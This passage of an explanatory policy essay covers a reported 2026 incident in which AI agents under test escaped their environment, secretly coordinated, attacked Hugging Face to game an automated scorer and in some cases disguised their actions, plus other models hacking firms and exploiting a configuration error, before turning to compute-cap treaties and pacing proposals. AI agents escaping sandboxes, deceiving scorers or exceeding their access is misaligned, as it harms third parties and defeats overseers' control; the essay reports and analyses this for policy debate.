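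War also pushed computing forward. British codebreakers at Bletchley Park began using Colossus, an electronic computer that helped them read German messages, early in 1944, and had ten of them by the end of the war. I. J. Good, who later described the ultraintelligent machine, worked with these computers. The US Army paid for another early computer, ENIAC, to calculate tables for aiming artillery. Its builders finished it too late for the war, and its first big job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb.

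A war over Taiwan might therefore destroy the best chip factories but also persuade governments to spend all they could on the remaining ones, much as they did on uranium.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

The most relevant scare so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, was testing its models' hacking ability with some of the usual safeguards turned off. The models got out of the closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) called this an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had gone to extreme lengths to do well on a narrow test.

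Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated how the agents behaved. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) is one investigator's personal account of the findings. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

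Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automated scorer so that they could fool it. Cotra had assumed that they were trying to steal the test answers. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group. In about 7 percent of the transcripts, an agent disguised what it was doing.

Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, that the system had not "gone rogue" and had basically cheated at what it was asked to do. He spoke the day after OpenAI's announcement, before outsiders knew how many agents were involved. His point still partly holds after the later findings, because the agents were trying to get a good score and don't seem to have wanted freedom or power for its own sake.

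### What came before the attack and what came after

Some of the calls for restraint in 2026 came before the attack. The dates below come from Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Cotra, and Ortutay (2026), in *A timeline of developments in AI safety*.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
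|---|---|
| 4 June | Anthropic calls for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and staff let the test continue |
| 7–13 July | Agents carry out the activity that the investigators later study |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models attacked Hugging Face |
| 28 July | Employees of AI companies publish the letter "Pacing the Frontier" |
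| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |
| 26 September | OpenAI announces a pause in training its most advanced models |
| 28 September | OpenAI delays the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra |

Anthropic made its call almost seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so the call can't have been a response to the attack. Anthropic said it was worried that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

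The attack's effect on the letter is harder to judge. The letter appeared a week after the disclosure, and Fortune (2026) described it as coming "in the wake of" the breach. The full text, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, doesn't mention the attack. The 1,224 signatories gave the automation of AI research as their reason, and Anthropic tied its support to research it had published in June. Organising such a letter across rival companies probably takes more than a week. The attack may well have brought in more signatures and much more publicity, but nobody can say how the letter would have fared without it.

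The effect on some individuals is clearer. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said it had forced the company to pause its own training. He added on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, signed the July letter and went further in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down, the attack and the speed at which AI has begun to improve AI.

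The pause that OpenAI announced in September had a different cause. A research model had used a configuration error that month to gain limited access to the internet, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that the pause lasted 11 days and ended on 1 October. So it must have begun around 20 September, several days before the company announced it.

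### Will a warning shot bring restraint?

People who expect AI to become dangerous often hope for a "warning shot", an accident frightening enough to change policy but small enough to survive. OpenAI called the Hugging Face attack a warning shot, according to *OpenAI: Hugging Face Incident a "Warning Shot" to the World* (Muncaster, 2026).

There is a decent case that warning shots work. Altman and Amodei, who run two of the competing AI companies, both changed what they said in public within about two months. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra when its researchers raised safety concerns about it. Mowshowitz writes that before the attack he would have called it premature to make AI companies slow down, but afterwards he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix its models. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* argues that even a vague letter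 is valuable, because it brings slowdowns into mainstream debate and gives think tanks an endorsement to cite.

A public accident may also help with the problem of trust, since two rivals need less trust when both know that the race is very dangerous. If both see the same accident, each can assume that the other has become more worried, which neither could assume after a private warning. Several incidents had already happened without the public knowing. Google's Gemini model hacked three companies during tests in May, and an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June. Both incidents became public only in September, as Ortutay recounts, and Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach.

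The Soviet Union at first kept the Chernobyl accident quiet. Within five months, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents with effects across borders. Countries give up much less by accepting disclosure rules than by abandoning a technology, so such rules are perhaps the most likely result of a scare.

The case against begins with how OpenAI responded to earlier warnings. Its staff decided that the alert of 27 June was no reason to stop the test. Months before, two employees had told executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its models during testing, according to a New York Times report that Marcus (2026) relays in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. The employees' warning had described roughly the right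 problem. Marcus, a long-standing critic of the company, wants its management replaced.

People can also draw different lessons from the same accident without making an arithmetic mistake. Suppose two officials each initially see a 20 percent chance that AI will escape human control if development continues at its current speed. One thinks an accident like this is three times as likely if that is true as if it is false, so she raises her odds from 1:4 to 3:4, or about 43 percent. The other thinks careless security would have produced the same accident either way, and stays at 20 percent.

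Something like this happened in 2026. Industry critics blamed poor security at the companies. *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (Barry, 2026) argues that expert assessments and tests of hacking ability had already suggested that the leading models could carry out such an attack, so the attack was weak evidence about capabilities for well-informed people. Cotra was surprised mostly by the number of agents, their cooperation and their attempts to deceive the scorer. These are better reasons for alarm than the hacking skill, but they take longer to explain, and the report that described them came out five weeks after the headlines.

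Some organisations responded to the hacking attack by seeking wider access to AI. Hugging Face had been unable to use the leading American models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. Platformer, a technology newsletter, reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open AI tools for security. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said that every defender should have broad access to AI. This response is reasonable, and it would probably spread the technology faster. After the investigators' report, Platformer described a new debate over whether the findings were a reason for lawmakers to speed up work on ways to pace development.

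A great deal of money is also at stake. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the US stock market is tied to AI and that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. Utilities had much less to lose by giving up reactors after Three Mile Island, because they had already mostly stopped ordering them.

Amodei admits that the attack is easy to dismiss because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An accident that large would be much harder to ignore, but it might also be much harder to stop. Cotra thinks the attack was more than halfway from the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier to a full AI takeover, and she isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late. Her estimate is a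 personal judgement, and no one has a good scale for measuring this.

Another warning might still have more effect if governments already had a plan. Kennedy and Khrushchev could sign a test ban within ten months of the Cuban crisis because their negotiators had spent years on it. In 1946, diplomats had to invent a system of atomic control while one side was still testing bombs. The employees who signed the July letter asked for the kind of preparation that was missing in 1946. They wanted the US government to support work on the technical and legal tools for a slowdown before one was needed, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

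## Agreements not to build: from Joy's relinquishment to limits on computing power

People had asked for agreements not to build dangerous machines long before the employees' letter of July 2026, but for years nobody could explain how to enforce one. The best-known early appeal came from Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) argued that people should give up some kinds of research altogether, which he called relinquishment.

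### Joy's case

Joy said his worry began in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. One passage argued that people might drift into such dependence on machines that turning them off "would amount to suicide", much as the professor in *Erewhon* had feared. Kurzweil did not name the passage's author until the next page. It was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy thought Kaczynski was criminally insane but felt he had to answer the argument.

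Joy feared genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building things on the scale of molecules). He expected computers by 2030 to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, and thought this would be enough for an intelligent robot.

Joy argued that these technologies differ from earlier weapons because their products can copy themselves. A bomb explodes only once, but a single object that doubled every hour would number more than 16 million after a day, so one laboratory accident could cause a catastrophe. Nuclear weapons also required scarce materials and secret information, and chemical and biological weapons usually required large facilities. Joy thought that a small group, or even one person, could misuse the new technologies with knowledge alone. Governments had developed the older weapons in their own laboratories, while companies were developing the new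 technologies for profit, through many small advances that each made sense. This point about companies is close to Vinge's argument about competition.

Some people proposed leaving Earth to escape the danger, but Joy asked who would take responsibility for those left behind. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system against runaway replicators. Joy objected that the shield might attack the living world it was supposed to protect. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice.

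Joy was vague about what to relinquish. He wanted to limit "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge", but he didn't list any experiments or machines to ban, and he thought that rice engineered to contain vitamin A was probably a good thing. In his most concrete commitment, he wrote that he would have to stop his own work on making software more reliable if he came to believe that it made the world more dangerous.

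Joy's model was the American decision to give up biological weapons. He explained that inventing such weapons would take enormous effort, but terrorists and hostile countries could then copy them easily, so the United States was safer if nobody invented them. This is a good reply to Vinge, because it shows that developing a technology first can make it easier for others to get it. The argument applies fairly well to AI models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy.

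### What Joy left unsolved

*Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), a reply published within weeks on the website Extropy.org, called Joy's thoughts about relinquishment unrealistic. Enforcement was the weakest part of his proposal. Joy wanted verification similar to that for biological weapons, but "on an unprecedented scale". However, the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly violated it for years. Joy also relied on scientists to take an ethical oath and report violations, even if they suffered greatly for it.

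Joy recognised that verification gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to distinguish from legitimate work, and he admitted that the new technologies don't divide neatly into military and commercial uses. By his own standard, then, verification would be extremely hard. The feature that alarmed him most also undermines his remedy. He pointed out that ideas, unlike uranium, don't need mining and that anyone can copy them, so if knowledge alone is enough to cause a disaster, inspectors have no material to track.

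AI turned out to be easier to inspect than Joy's argument implies. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make the best ones. Chips are therefore a little like uranium in being hard to produce, and later proposals for a ban mostly rely on controlling them.

### From a pause to a prohibition

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause, for at least six months, the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed it, but the leading laboratories didn't pause.

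A week later, in *Time*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that six months was far too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. Governments would track every AI chip sold, cap training compute and lower the cap as training methods improved. That November, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put a similar cap into treaty language. The draft treaty also provided for emergency plans, protection for whistleblowers and talks on an international enforcement agency.

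The Statement on Superintelligence, the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 call for a prohibition, was signed by tens of thousands of people. It set two conditions for lifting the ban: broad scientific consensus that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably", and "strong public buy-in". The public could therefore keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied. But the Statement doesn't specify who would judge whether either condition had been met, and scientists may find it difficult to agree about the safety of a machine that nobody has built. The ban might last indefinitely, even though its supporters describe it as a postponement.

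### The draft treaty of 2025

A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that Yudkowsky cofounded, published a detailed plan for such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out fifteen articles with commentary. They describe their figures as best guesses. The main ones are these:

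| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10²⁴ operations |
| Further training of an existing model | Banned above 10²³ operations |
| Training that needs approval | Anything above 10²² operations |
| Chips that must be in monitored facilities | Any cluster equivalent to more than 16 H100s |
| Register of these clusters | Due within 120 days, with updates at least every 90 days |
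| Moving AI chips | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Up to 20 a year in each country, with access within 24 hours |
| Answering a complaint | Acknowledgement within 36 hours, explanation within 5 days |
| Leaving the treaty | 12 months' notice |

The H100 is an Nvidia chip that AI companies have used widely, and sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their theoretical speed, they perform 10²² operations in about a week and 10²⁴ in two years. The limit on clusters therefore supports the limits on training, because somebody with a legal, unmonitored cluster would need about two years to break the main training limit.

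The limit of 10²⁴ operations was already below the state of the art when Scher and colleagues proposed it. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 had taken about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of 2025. Under the treaty, people could keep using those models but could not improve them much. Anyone planning a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would have to hand over the code, give inspectors access to the training data, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the site and approve the run in writing. The treaty's technical staff could make exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

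Finding the chips is the hardest practical step. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with 100,000 H100s are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. The treaty's limit is 16, so governments would also need sales records, compulsory reporting and informers.

New chips are easier to follow, because their production depends mainly on TSMC, ASML and two or three makers of special memory. Inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the treaty would normally get neither chips nor chipmaking equipment, which would give them a reason to join.

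Inspectors would then have to check what the chips are doing. They could use cameras, measure electricity and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to see whether the results match. They could also require slow cables between the chips, which would allow people to use existing AI systems but not to train large new ones, because with the methods of 2025, training requires chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model does. If inspectors couldn't tell what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off.

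### Who would enforce it

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and each would have a veto. Scher and colleagues estimate that a US pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that an agreement binding only the two countries might gain a couple of years. These are rough guesses at how long it would take Vinge's "someone else" to catch up.

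The veto, which Bernard Baruch's 1946 plan ruled out, makes it easier for the two powers to sign but weakens the inspections. The Council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, so either country could block an inspection of its own sites. To monitor the other, each would then have to rely on spies, satellites and whistleblowers, to whom other countries would offer asylum.

Each country would set its own penalties for forbidden research, severe enough to deter it. A country that broke the treaty could face closer monitoring, the loss of its chips, or sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage, seize or bomb the hardware. It could not use this as an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A country that left the treaty would have to give up or disable its large clusters, and it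 would still risk an attack if it tried to build a superintelligence.

Such threats might well restrain a small country. They are much less believable against the United States or China, since an attack on either could start a nuclear war. So the treaty depends mainly on both governments continuing to think that a superintelligence would be a disaster for them too. In the game with two rivals, where each would hold back if it could count on the other, inspections help by giving each side grounds for trust. They wouldn't persuade a government that preferred to win.

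Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, and they suggest starting with smaller steps, such as declarations, hotlines and sharing information about large training runs. They also admit that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but they argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people at a private company could end up controlling the most powerful technology ever made. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and controllable, but people who doubt either would see only the risk from surveillance.

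### Deterrence without an agreement

Governments might also hold each other back without signing an agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM, a name modelled on mutual assured destruction. Large AI projects are vulnerable to sabotage, so a government that expects its rivals to sabotage any project that threatens them has less reason to start one. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist and are not recommending attacks.

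In the game with two rivals, and before counting any disaster, A gets 4 by racing alone and 3 if both sides refrain. Suppose B can sabotage A's project, leaving A with nothing. Racing is then worth 4 × (1 − *q*) to A, where *q* is the chance that the sabotage succeeds. If *q* is above one-quarter, A does better by refraining. The threat of sabotage has an advantage over a treaty because A doesn't need to trust B or fear AI for it to work.

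But B has to know about the project, and both sides have to understand which projects would provoke an attack. A treaty sets numerical limits, while a government that relies on deterrence has to guess what its rival will tolerate. *Against racing to AGI* concludes that deterrence might temporarily slow the most advanced projects but is unlikely to stop progress permanently. It also warns that companies and governments may learn to protect their projects from cyberattacks and other sabotage. Deterrence would then rely on the threat of a missile strike, which would be dangerously unstable.

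Deterrence and treaties are also both weakened as computing needs fall, because they work best when a dangerous project needs an enormous data centre, and the size needed for a given project keeps shrinking.

### How a cap wears out

A cap on training compute wears out as algorithmic efficiency, the capability that each operation buys, improves. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* each year, a model that takes *D* operations today will fit under a cap of *C* operations after

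*t* = ln(*D*/*C*) / ln(*g*)

years. Suppose that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today, that the cap is 10²⁴, and that efficiency rises sixfold a year. The model is a thousand times too large for the cap, so the cap holds for ln(1000)/ln(6), or about 3.9 years. The requirement falls to about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations after one year, 2.8 × 10²⁵ after two and 4.6 × 10²⁴ after three. Before the end of the fourth year, someone could train the model legally.

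The sixfold figure comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), in which Ho, Denain and colleagues combined 38 tests to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They estimated the effect of training compute from Meta's Llama models, because models within each generation differ in size but share the same methods. Capability rose by an average of 0.168 units each time compute grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). Among the leading models of all developers, capability rose by 0.297 units a year more than the growth in compute could explain. Achieving that extra gain through compute alone would require multiplying training compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or roughly six, each year.

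The estimate is very uncertain, mainly because it depends on only three generations of Llama models, which separately gave gains of about 4, 5 and 20 times a year. Ho and colleagues give a full range of 1 to 50. When they considered only the models with the most efficient methods, their central estimate rose to nine. Progress in an earlier period was much slower. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about 1.7 a year. For the same cap and the same dangerous model, these rates give very different results:

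| Yearly gain in efficiency | How long the cap holds |
|---|---|
| 1.7 times (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 12.8 years |
| 3 times (the figure Scher and colleagues use) | 6.3 years |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues' central estimate) | 3.9 years |
| 9 times (their estimate for the most efficient methods) | 3.1 years |
| 50 times (the top of their range) | 1.8 years |

At sixfold a year, making the cap ten times lower gains only about 15 months. Governments could instead keep lowering it, as Yudkowsky proposed, but they would have to lower the limit on unmonitored clusters too. A limit of 16 H100s would need to fall to a single chip in about a year and a half, and inspectors would then have to monitor small offices and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and think it would be wrong to try.

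### Why the draft restricts research too

Slowing the improvement in methods is the only remaining way to preserve the cap, so the draft treaty also restricts research. The restrictions cover better ways of training general-purpose AI, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and better AI chips and chipmaking. Officials would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. Members could not fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal.

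Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. In the example above, another advance of that size would shorten the 3.9 years by about 13 months, perhaps with little warning. They also fear that someone will find an entirely different approach to AI that needs far less computing power.

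The research ban wouldn't have to work perfectly. If it reduced the yearly gain from 6 times to 1.5 times, the cap would hold for about 17 years instead of 3.9. The cap itself might slow research a little, but companies could still run as many small experiments as they liked. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes restricting all the compute that companies use to improve AI's capabilities. That would cover small experiments too, but officials would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities work.

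A research ban would have the same problem as Joy's relinquishment, because inspectors would have to find ideas. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that only a few hundred people are critical to the leading models. Governments could monitor that many people by interviewing them, tracking where they work, and placing auditors in some organisations. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and a new approach might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers.

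*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how governments could verify compliance with such a ban, but leaves open exactly which research the ban should cover. It notes that the choice of inspectors affects both the security risks and the chance that governments would accept them. That seems right, since a country that lets in foreign auditors risks revealing its best methods.

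To enforce its research ban, the draft treaty mostly relies on interviews and whistleblowers, as Joy might have suggested. But as long as the cap on computing power holds, anyone who breaks the ban has to find a large number of chips to benefit from a new method, so the ban can work even if some violators aren't caught immediately.

### How little compute recent models needed

The example assumed that a dangerous model would take 10²⁷ operations today, but it might take fewer. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan released figures on the training of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Most of the Claude models the company released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). These models include some that advanced the state of the art, and some took far fewer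 operations, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that much of the recent gain in capability had come from better algorithms.

If a dangerous model needs 10²⁶ operations, the cap in the example holds for about 2.6 years instead of 3.9, and if it needs only 10²⁵, for 15 months. With sixfold improvement a year, a run at the draft's own figure of 10²⁴ operations in November 2026 would produce roughly what 6 × 10²⁴ operations, more than DeepSeek-R1 had used, produced when Scher and colleagues published. They had expected something like this, and their draft would let the treaty's officials lower the limits quickly. But the treaty was never adopted, so nothing has slowed the research.

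In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong, called the news really bad for most plans that depend on verifying compute. Another user replied that the news concerned most Claude models, not all, and that the largest ones may have used more compute. The reply is correct but only partly reassuring, because a cap has to stop the smallest dangerous model, whatever the size of the largest one.

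Laws with fixed thresholds have the same problem. Anthropic accepted 10²⁶ operations as a starting point when it supported a California law on large AI models. McCandlish now says that this threshold misses some capable models and that relying on it alone left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. By the formula, this tenfold reduction offsets only about 15 months of progress.

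Governments could limit a model's abilities instead of its training compute, and such a limit wouldn't become less effective over time in the same way. Scher and colleagues would have preferred this, but nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities before training it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks this is much better than compute alone, because so much of the recent acceleration comes from efficiency. Kaplan also finds it useful, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A developer could therefore stay within a limit on loss and still make a model much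 more capable.

### What happens when the ban ends

Some critics argue that a ban would only delay progress. Factories would go on making chips, and developers could use all of them at once when the ban ended. If the cap were 10²⁴ operations and the world's data centres could support a run of 10²⁷ by the time the ban ended, the largest training run could suddenly grow a thousandfold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, finds that the company's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If training runs normally grew at the same rate, a thousandfold increase would take about five years. After the ban, that growth could arrive in months, which would leave little time to notice problems in weaker models before stronger ones appeared.

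This would make progress faster after the ban, but developers would still reach the same level later than they would have without one. Governments could also raise the cap gradually. If it rose fourfold a year, training runs could not reach 10²⁷ for about five years, however many chips had been stockpiled. The draft treaty also allows limits on yearly chip production, partly to prevent stockpiling. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years anyway, so most of the stock would be fairly recent.

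Improvements in methods can also accumulate during a ban. If efficiency kept rising sixfold a year through a five-year ban, each operation would accomplish almost 8,000 times as much by the end. This would multiply any gain from additional chips. Limits on research would therefore reduce the jump in capability when the ban ends, as well as making the cap last longer.

These replies work for a ban that is ended deliberately. If a ban collapses, nobody is left to raise the cap gradually, and the chips are already in place. Scher and colleagues considered dismantling the chips and the factories, which a country might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against it because they wanted people to keep the benefits of existing AI and expected inspectors to catch a violation in time. That choice is reasonable, but it makes the first few months after a collapse much more dangerous.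 The draft's main protection is its rule that a country must give up or disable its large clusters before leaving, which would be hard to enforce against the United States or China.

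## Slowing development without stopping it

A ban may be most dangerous at the moment it ends. Pacing seems to avoid that moment because it never stops development. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) likens it to flattening a curve. Developers would speed up or slow down depending on whether security and institutions were keeping up. He also complains that nobody knows what this would involve in practice, and the proposals of 2026 differ greatly in how much they would slow development.

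### The letter of July 2026

"Pacing the Frontier", the open letter of 28 July 2026, gave the idea its name. Its signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and younger companies such as Thinking Machines (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026), and included senior executives (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

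The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical tools and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). The word "automated" is important because they said the leading companies believed they could be close to automating AI research.

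Asking for the ability to slow development is much easier than agreeing to slow it, which probably helped OpenAI and Anthropic to endorse the letter so quickly. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a policy writer who signed the letter, as saying that he and most of the signatories he knew wanted only a temporary slowdown, to a pace still much faster than the present one. In the halving series, where each generation of machines takes half as long as the one before, Ball wants to keep the later waits from becoming too short without lengthening the first ones.

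IFP, a think tank, proposes a similar conditional rule. Officials would decide in advance which kinds of automated research could pose severe risks. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move computing power and staff to other work, such as new applications of existing AI.

### Amodei's three steps

In his September essay, Amodei called for slower progress straight away. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

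1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The evaluators make the other steps possible, since a company has little reason to slow down if it can't tell whether its rivals have. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He says some agreements between companies are legally difficult and need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. He also wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports to China while seeking China's cooperation on safety, a combination China may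 be reluctant to accept.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense when people proposed one in 2023, because researchers could have done little with the time. The models of that year couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models are far more informative. He believes the risk would fall greatly if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and if researchers used that time well.

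Waiting until models are worth studying makes sense for laboratory research, but governments could also have used an earlier pause to train inspectors or draft a treaty, as diplomats did for years before the 1963 nuclear test ban. Waiting also means slowing down when companies have the most money at stake, much as the professor in *Erewhon* feared.

### The outline of November

On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a federal law for companies at or near the frontier. It has five elements:

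- risk assessments whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally, and public disclosure of serious incidents;
- compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, with government power to block a model's release, training or internal use;
- embedded evaluators at every frontier company;
- a waiting period before a much stronger model may help build the next one;
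- capability thresholds beyond which a company may not train or deploy a model unless its safety and security have improved to match.

The waiting period is the newest of these proposals. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a model with "significantly greater capabilities" to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

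Amodei treats recursive self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to write code for filtering data and to speed up the arithmetic on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervention or understanding. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to do that, and he proposes the wait as a way to draw a line somewhere between the two.

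He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

### What a wait does to the halving series

Ten generations of the halving series take about 240 days. A 90-day wait between each generation and the next adds nine waits, or 810 days, which brings the total to about 1,050. For *n* generations the total in days is

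240 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) + 90 × (*n* − 1)

The first part never reaches 240, but the second grows without limit, so the process no longer has an end point. Later generations arrive at a rate of about four a year, however capable the machines become. The tenth follows the ninth after three months instead of less than six hours.

This assumes that research stops during each wait. Under Amodei's rule it would continue, because the company could still use its older models. Suppose that each generation does research twice as fast as the one before, and that the wait is again 90 days. The company finishes the first new model on day 120 but can't use it for research until day 210. By then, the company has done three-quarters of the work on the second model with its older tools, and it completes the rest in 15 days with the first new model. If it continues this way, ten generations take about 431 days instead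 of 1,050.

| Length of the wait | Days for ten generations if research stops during each wait | Days if older models carry on |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | 240 |
| 14 days | 366 | 284 |
| 60 days | 780 | 383 |
| 90 days | 1,050 | 431 |
| 270 days | 2,670 | 641 |

The last column still has no end point, but the generations come faster and faster. With a 90-day wait, the tenth arrives only about a week after the ninth.

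More detailed models give similar results. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, also because the best model already in use is only slightly behind the new one. The table gives 143 days for a 60-day wait and 44 for a 14-day wait, though the close match is partly luck. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, looked at earlier milestones. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), he estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock also used the AI Futures Project's model, so the two estimates aren't independent.

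A wait of this length therefore adds much less than the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for, but a much longer one might be enough. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that, for AI research, companies be allowed to use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. In the table, a wait of about that length (270 days) adds about 13 months.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, explains more generally why such a delay matters. He defines a number *R*, the strength of the feedback from better AI to faster research, divided by the rate at which further research gets harder. If *R* is above 1, small gains in capability compound. The delay *τ* before a gain comes back as better research doesn't affect whether gains compound, but it does affect how fast. When research is very quick, a gain grows at a rate of about

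ln(*R*) / *τ*

which means that it multiplies by *R* once in every delay. More staff and chips can't push it beyond that. If the delay rises from 30 days to 120 because of a 90-day wait, the same growth takes four times as long.

A wait therefore has the most effect in the situation Amodei fears, and little effect if AI research stays slow. The AI Futures Project considers this a political advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself would expect to lose little by accepting the rule.

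### Large steps, small steps and rivals

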